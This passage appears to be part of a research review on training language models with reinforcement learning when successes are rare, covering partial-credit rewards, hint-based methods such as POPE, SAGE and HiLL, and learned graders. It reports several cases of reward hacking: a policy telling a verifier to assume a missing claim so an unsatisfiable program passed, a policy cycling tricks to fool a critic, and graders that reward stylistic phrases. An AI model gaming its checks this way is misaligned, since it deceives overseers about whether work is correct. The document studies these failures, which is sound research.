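| Training | Annotations only | Program and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit plus bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In the last column, the two rewards differ by 28 of 124 test programs. This is too large to be chance in the test set, but it comes from one run with each reward. In the middle column, they differ by only two programs.

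The model started closer to zero on a second benchmark, where it had to write annotations for programs based on real software projects. Training with partial credit raised its success rate from 3.1% to 68.8%. Ma and colleagues regard this as their clearest evidence that partial credit works when almost every attempt fails, but they compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward only on DafnyBench. On the same task, models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never exceeded 3.4%, and 120 steps of training didn't help the largest of them. Like the results on the harder tape puzzles, this suggests that partial credit can't replace abilities the model lacks.

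### When partial credit discourages giving up

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) found a drawback that they would have missed by looking only at the success rate. Their task removes one condition from a true theorem and asks the policy for an example that meets the remaining conditions but violates the conclusion. For instance, a continuous function on a closed interval must be bounded, but if the interval need not be closed, 1/*x* between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. A short program checks each condition separately, which makes partial credit easy to give.

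| Response | With partial credit | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Meets the conditions but doesn't violate the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| Meets no condition and doesn't violate the conclusion | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gives up | −0.20 | 0 |

Over four training runs, policies trained with the two rewards found counterexamples at about the same rate, averaging 49% with partial credit and 46% without. The base model's rate was 30%. Zouak and colleagues then showed the trained policies 347 true theorems, which have no counterexample. The policies trained on outcomes alone recognized 66% of these as true, while those trained with partial credit recognized only 33%.

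They describe this as a loss of calibration, meaning whether the policy will decline to answer rather than calibration error in the usual sense. They attribute it to partial credit, which always gave a failed counterexample more reward than giving up, so the policy learned to offer a counterexample every time.

That seems right, but partial credit may not be the main cause. The partial-credit reward also includes a 0.30 penalty for giving up, which the other reward lacks. A failed counterexample earns between 0.30 and 0.55 more than giving up, and the penalty accounts for 0.30 of this. A run with partial credit but no penalty would have separated the two causes. The gap was also much smaller when Zouak and colleagues asked only whether each theorem was true. The averages were then 71% and 75%, and partial credit did better in one of the four runs.

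The two October papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues measured whether the policy solved tasks that have a solution, and they deliberately made not answering worse than any honest attempt. Zouak and colleagues also tested tasks where the right response is to give up. One of Ma and colleagues' examples shows the same pressure to answer when giving up would be right. The policy identified the specification as impossible to satisfy, but then instructed the verifier to assume the missing claim. The verifier accepted the program, and only the audit caught the problem.

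Partial credit also differs between verifying programs and searching for counterexamples. A finished program must satisfy every proof obligation, so proving one more is usually progress. A counterexample must also meet all the remaining conditions, but many ordinary objects meet them without coming any closer to violating the conclusion. As with the ranked failures in robotics and games, partial credit helps when the better of two failed attempts is closer to success.

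### Using these methods with a learned grader

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to a test without a trusted checker. In its experiment, a model improved itself on logic puzzles about groups of people. Training on puzzles with two or three people before those with four or five raised average accuracy from 31.0% to 44.8%, compared with 41.2% when the puzzles were mixed from the start. The researchers suggest that starting with easy puzzles reduces errors in the model's own verdicts. But the easy-first order also helped when the verdicts were perfect, so the benefit may have little to do with grading. The starting accuracy of 31% is also far from zero. We can therefore only infer how a learned grader would change the other results.

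A curriculum should help the grader as much as the policy. If training on smaller networks first raises the success rate on the hard ones from 0.1% to 65%, collecting 500 correct attempts takes about 770 tries instead of 500,000. For a grader with a fixed true positive rate of 50% and false positive rate of 5%, the same increase raises precision from 1% to 95%.

These benefits depend on retraining the grader at each level, because the policy's attempts change as tasks get harder. A grader trained on tasks that are too easy can also learn a check that doesn't work on harder ones. On a network with branches of length two, a grader only has to check that the destination appears next to the centre in the list. That check can't determine whether a path of length ten is valid.

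Mixing difficulty levels makes a pooled AUC even more misleading. Suppose half of the grader's training attempts are on easy tasks with an 80% success rate and half are on hard tasks with a 0.1% success rate. A grader that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would have an AUC of 0.92, even if it couldn't tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same level. The team would therefore have to test the grader separately at each level.

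Every difficulty level also needs a source of labels. If trusted labels stop at medium difficulty, the grader has to label the first hard successes itself, as in the last rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2. The levels should then be close together, so that the grader never has to judge attempts very different from those it was trained on.

Following partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward would be even riskier if a learned grader gave the rewards. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the 450 steps of flat reward contained about 345,000 attempts, nearly all failures. A learned grader with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have accepted about 345 of those failures, or roughly ten for each real success if the success rate was 0.01%. If the wrongly accepted programs shared a style that GRPO then reinforced, the reward could have jumped as suddenly as it did when the policy learned the task.

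## Demonstrations and hints that supply the first successes

When a policy fails every attempt at a task with a known solution, a team can give it part of that solution and let it finish the rest. Some attempts then succeed, so the optimizer has something to reinforce. The difficulty is getting the policy to succeed later without the help.

### Starting partway through a demonstration

An early example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so far apart that random play almost never reaches one. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) started each of the agent's games from a saved point in one recorded demonstration. They used points near the end first, then moved further back once the agent could finish from there.

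Suppose a reward requires ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time. Random play succeeds about once in a million tries. An agent that starts one move from the reward needs about four tries, and each step back adds about four more because the agent has already learned the later moves, for a total of roughly 40. Later tries take longer, so training time grows with the square of the distance between rewards, as Salimans and Chen found, instead of exponentially. Their agent maximized the game's score instead of copying the demonstration, and it reached 74,500 points, more than any previously published result.

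A language model's state is the text so far, so putting the opening of a solution in the prompt lets the model start partway through the task. It is less clear how much of the solution the model needs. In tests that involved no training, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models increasingly large portions of a reference solution, reworded to hide the final answer. Accuracy rose smoothly even for models that scored near zero without help. But when the portion was the solution's opening, accuracy changed little until most of the solution was visible. Showing a random half of the words helped with less of the solution visible.

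*ADHint* (2025) reports that training worked better with hints of about 20% of the solution than with longer or shorter ones. At that length, the average reward on hinted attempts was already 0.5 to 0.7, so harder problems might well need longer hints.

### POPE: finishing a solution that a person began

Qu and colleagues applied the idea to the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. Their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), works as follows:

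1. For each problem, they cut a reference solution, such as a human-written one, at several evenly spaced points.
2. The base policy tries to finish from each cut. The shortest opening that leads to at least one success becomes the hint. If none does, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. The prompt gives the problem and the opening, and tells the policy to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
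4. The policy trains on equal numbers of prompts with and without the opening, and earns a reward if its final answer is correct.

The optimizer reinforces only what the policy writes. The opening is part of the prompt, so training doesn't push the policy to imitate the way people write.

Qu and colleagues had first tried to make the policy explore more on its own. They added a reward for entropy, the randomness of its word-by-word choices. Entropy rose out of control, and the share of problems with no success in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. They also loosened the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a token, since this limit can hold back learning from rare successes. This also increased entropy without solving more problems. Rewarding the policy for pass@*k* made results worse as *k* grew. This reward gives no signal when every attempt fails,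 and when one succeeds, it gives some of the credit to the failed attempts in order to preserve variety.

Random word choices are a poor way to find a long solution, so the policy needs a different idea near the start. As a rough calculation, suppose an attempt has 2,000 tokens and each has a 0.1% chance of ruining it. About 14% of attempts then avoid a ruinous token. If extra randomness raises the chance per token to 1%, only about two in a billion do.

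### Why the skill carries over to the bare problem

Qu and colleagues explain why practice with a hint can help a policy solve a problem without one by splitting the problem into reaching a promising position and finishing from there. For example, a policy that reaches such a position in 2% of attempts and finishes from it 1% of the time solves the problem without a hint once in 5,000 attempts, so 0.16% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. When a hint supplies the opening, 7.7% of groups contain one. If training with the hint raises the finishing rate to 60%, the success rate without it rises to 1.2%, even though the policy has learned nothing about the opening. About 9% of groups without a hint then contain a success, so ordinary reinforcement learning can take over.

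This works only if the policy sometimes reaches positions like those in the human solution on its own. Qu and colleagues argue that backtracking makes this more likely. A model that rechecks the given steps while finishing a hinted attempt also practises working from earlier positions, which are closer to the problem without a hint.

One test of this explanation changed the instruction so that the policy had to continue from the hinted opening without restating or referring to it. The policy trained this way solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it. In one example, the policy trained with the original instruction solved the problem without the hint by reusing ideas from its hinted attempts, while the policy trained with the changed instruction took an unrelated approach. The result supports the explanation and shows that success on hinted prompts is a poor measure of progress.

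The table compares training with and without the openings. All tests used bare problems, and HMMT 2025 is a competition harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

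The openings used as hints helped most when easy problems would otherwise have interfered with learning the hard ones. When training used only hard problems, the gain in pass@16 amounted to about 25 of the 256 problems. Training without hints made a third of them solvable, and more than half remained unsolved in 16 attempts even with POPE. The model had also trained on these problems, so the HMMT results are better evidence of a general skill.

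Training the policy to imitate the solutions worked much worse. After fine-tuning on the full solutions, the policy solved 2.0% of the hard problems on one attempt, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. After fine-tuning on the opening plus the policy's own successful continuation, the same two scores were 5.1% and 38.1%. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made virtually no more hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone.

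### Who writes the hint and when it goes away

Three other designs from 2026 also put the hint in the prompt during training and leave it out afterwards:

| Method | Who writes the hint | When the policy goes without it |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | A person or other outside source | On half of the training prompts |
| SAGE | The policy, after reading a reference solution | Whenever an attempt without it succeeds |
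| HiLL | A second model in training | Whenever an attempt without it succeeds |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Taken from a recorded chain of reasoning | Gradually, on a fixed schedule |

Liao and colleagues developed SAGE, in which the policy turns a reference solution into a short plan that serves as a hint. The policy first tries the problem without a hint. If all attempts in the group fail, it writes a hint and tries again, with up to three levels of detail. Liao and colleagues proved that the ideal hint makes half of the attempts succeed, since this gives the best chance of a group with both successes and failures. As the policy improves, the same hint makes more than half of the attempts succeed, so it is no longer ideal.

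In a test with Qwen3-4B on 4,500 problems that it had never solved in an earlier training run, hints written by the current policy raised accuracy about 2.9 points more than hints fixed in advance. Using ten fixed hints per problem instead of one narrowed the gap by only 0.9 points.

Liao and colleagues also tried a shortcut for teaching the policy to work without the hint: they generated attempts with the hint but reinforced them as responses to the problem alone. Average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% for the normal method. The shortcut trains the policy on text it would rarely have written from that prompt, so it has some of the same drawbacks as imitation.

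In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate hint writer alongside the policy. Their method, HiLL, steps in when all eight attempts fail. The hint writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The policy makes eight new attempts with each. To judge whether the benefit will last, Xia and colleagues define hint reliance, an average over the correct attempts τ made with hint *h* on problem *q*:

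$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\ \text{correct}}\big[\ln \pi(\tau \mid q, h) - \ln \pi(\tau \mid q)\big]$$

Reliance is high if the policy would hardly ever have written those attempts without the hint. If *p*ₕ is the success rate with the hint and *p* the rate without it, they proved that

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}.$$

A hint with a 50% success rate and a reliance of 3 therefore guarantees a success rate of at least 2.5% on the bare problem. The hint writer's reward is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by a penalty for reliance:

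$$\big(1 - p_h^8 - (1-p_h)^8\big)\; e^{-\max(\hat\rho,\,0)/0.3}$$

Here ρ̂ is the reliance per token, so the penalty is much gentler than the theorem might suggest. Over a 1,000-token solution, a reliance of 0.01 per token adds up to 10, which reduces the guarantee by a factor of 22,000 but the reward by only 3%. Some leniency is unavoidable when success is rare, because the inequality implies that reliance is at least ln(*p*ₕ/*p*). A hint that raises success from one in a million to 50% must therefore have a reliance of at least 13. The theorem also describes only the current policy, not what it will learn from the hint.

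Xia and colleagues used the same 15,000 training problems as Liao and colleagues, so the two groups' results are comparable. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 8.2% | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
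| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% | – |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% | – |

Hints improved on GRPO in every comparison, but only by one to three points. The reinforcement learning figures come from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by their scores on these same tests, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. The methods also trained for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation. With Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO, and HiLL took about 2.6 times as long. A faster version of SAGE, which sets the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and averaged 41.9%.

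SAGE cut the share of problems the model never solved during training from 40.2% to 30.0% for Llama, and from 10.3% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures count problems solved with hints as solved, so Llama failed on 30% of the problems even with help. They don't measure how many problems became solvable without hints.

The reliance penalty made the hints shorter and less mathematical, but one published example nearly gives away the answer. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. HiLL's hint mentions a triangle "yielding a result just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25, so an attempt that guessed 25 would earn full reward. Xia and colleagues present this hint as conceptual guidance, although they had instructed the system to reject hints that leak the answer.

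The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler scheme for a model that handles text, images and audio. The hint is the first part of a recorded chain of reasoning, and at training step *t* the share revealed is

$$h_t = h_0\, e^{-\gamma\, t\, P},$$

where *h*₀ is the initial share, γ sets the speed of withdrawal, and *P* is the model's pass@*k* on that problem before reinforcement learning. Hints therefore disappear faster on easier problems. But if the model never solved a problem at the start, *P* is zero and the formula never withdraws the hint at all, however much the model improves. Suppose *h*₀ is 50% and γ is 0.01. After 200 steps, a problem with a *P* of 0.5 has a hint of 18%, while one with a *P* of zero still has the full 50%. The schedule works least well on the problems that most need it. The report's detailed analyses cover two other parts of the system, so it isn't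 clear how much the hints contributed.

All four methods assume that the reward is trustworthy. If a learned grader wrongly accepted an attempt in a group where every attempt had failed, SAGE and HiLL would treat the problem as solved and offer no hint.

### When the grader learns to recognize the author

Demonstrations also give a learned grader the positive examples that a weak policy can't supply. But if every positive example comes from an expert and every negative one from the policy, the grader can get the labels right without learning what makes a solution correct.

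Suppose a team collects 1,000 correct expert solutions and 1,000 failed attempts by the policy. The phrase "we claim that" appears in 95% of the expert solutions and 1% of the policy's attempts. A grader that looks only for this phrase labels 97% of the examples correctly, and it does equally well on new examples collected the same way.

Now the policy makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 are correct, and the phrase is equally common in right and wrong ones. The grader accepts about 100 attempts, of which 0.1 is correct on average. Its true and false positive rates are both 1%, so its decisions carry no information about correctness. Worse, the policy can earn full reward by writing the phrase every time. A robot's classifier can fail in the same way by learning the lighting in a person's photographs. The experiments on software engineering suggest that adding the expert's failures partly remedies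 the problem.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) measured this problem in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-3B, on school mathematics problems against a grader that kept learning during training. The simplest version used expert solutions as positive examples and the policy's attempts as negative examples. They then counted an attempt as positive if its final answer matched the expert's, and finally added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negatives.

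| Grader's training data | Policy's accuracy | AUC | Gain from choosing among 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by author | 31% | 0.62 | 4 points |
| Labels by matching answers | 56% | 0.77 | 8 points |
| Altered expert solutions added | 56% | 0.85 | 18 points |

The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 with labels based on authorship to 0.54 with the full method. With the altered solutions, the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

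Most of the policy's improvement came from matching answers, which stops working when success is rare. If almost no attempt matches the expert's answer, nearly every attempt by the policy is still a negative, and nearly every positive is still an expert's. The altered solutions would still help, because they put the expert's style in both the positives and the negatives, but Fanconi and colleagues didn't test them alone. A grader could also learn to spot a changed symbol without learning to recognize a hopeless approach.

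Hints might solve this problem by raising the success rate. A team with an answer key could then collect correct attempts much faster, and the policy itself would have written them. The team would also need to include failed attempts made with hints, or the grader might learn to recognize the hint. None of the hint experiments above trained a grader this way.

### Rewards learned from expert reasoning

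With larger models and three data sets, Fanconi and colleagues' learned reward beat imitation in seven of nine comparisons, counting the best of three versions in each comparison. The versions differed in how often the grader scored the reasoning, and scoring only the end was usually best. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, scoring only the end gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for imitation and 89.0% for a reward based on the true answer. Scoring every token gave 38.4%.

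The method is described as free of an external verifier, but comparing a final answer with the expert's is much the same as using an answer key. On the harder AIME competitions, Qwen3-4B scored only 2% to 4%, whether trained by imitation or with the learned reward. Qu and colleagues measured 48% on AIME 2025 for the same base model without further training, so the low scores probably reflect the training or test set-up more than the difficulty of the problems.

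*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses author recognition to train the policy. A critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, without the policy's reasoning, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for being right, and the policy earns one for fooling it. A stylistic difference helps the critic only until the policy learns to copy the expert's style. The critic then has to find another difference, ideally a mistake in the policy's answer.

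Without the option to declare a tie, a critic comparing two equally good answers could only guess. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, it maximizes its expected reward by declaring one whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice. The policy also gets partial reward for a tie, so it isn't penalized when its answer is as good as the expert's.

| Task and policy | Before training | Imitation | Learned critic | Exact checker |
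|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24, is the closest of these tests to the case where the policy almost never succeeds. Starting from a 2% success rate, training with a critic that needed no correct attempts from the policy worked nearly as well as training with an exact checker. But at that rate, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would already have contained a correct one. The task also favours the critic, because a short expression leaves little room for style and is easy to check. On DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, and the critic scored about nine points below the checker with both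 policies.

The policy also learned to exploit the critic by cycling through a fixed set of tricks. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the critic's examples from the policy's past attempts, so that the critic wouldn't forget earlier tricks. Without those past attempts, the smaller policy's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, slightly below imitation. In poetry writing, where no checker exists, the 7B policy's poems beat the expert's 25.0% of the time with GPT-5 as judge, compared with 5.9% after imitation. The rewards and test scores swung up and down during the poetry training, so the method is less stable on tasks without a checker, where it would be most useful.

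### When nobody has a solution

Each of these methods needs an expert's work on every training problem. Liao and colleagues' policy wrote its own hints, but only after a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had solved the problem. They started with 94,000 problems and kept the 64,000 for which they could confirm that DeepSeek-R1's solution was correct. The problems they dropped probably included many of the hardest.

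Qu and colleagues point out that on some problems the model lacks the knowledge to use a hint, even when a solution is available. They suggest that such problems may require training on the solution itself, although imitation was harmful in their experiments.

If nobody has a solution, a team can construct problems around known answers, as with the planted Hamiltonian cycles. This produces positive examples, but not for the problem the team wanted to solve. The team can also try easier tasks, give partial credit or search for unusual attempts.

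Hints can also come from people who don't have a finished solution. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem may still have several ideas for how to begin. Suppose there are 20 possible openings, and one of them works and gives the policy a 5% chance of finishing. Sixty attempts from each opening, or 1,200 in all, would include a success about 95% of the time. If the success rate without a hint were 0.01%, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 30,000 attempts.

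This requires a trusted checker. A learned grader with a 5% false positive rate would accept about 60 failures, spread over all 20 openings, and the team would have no reference solution to compare them with.
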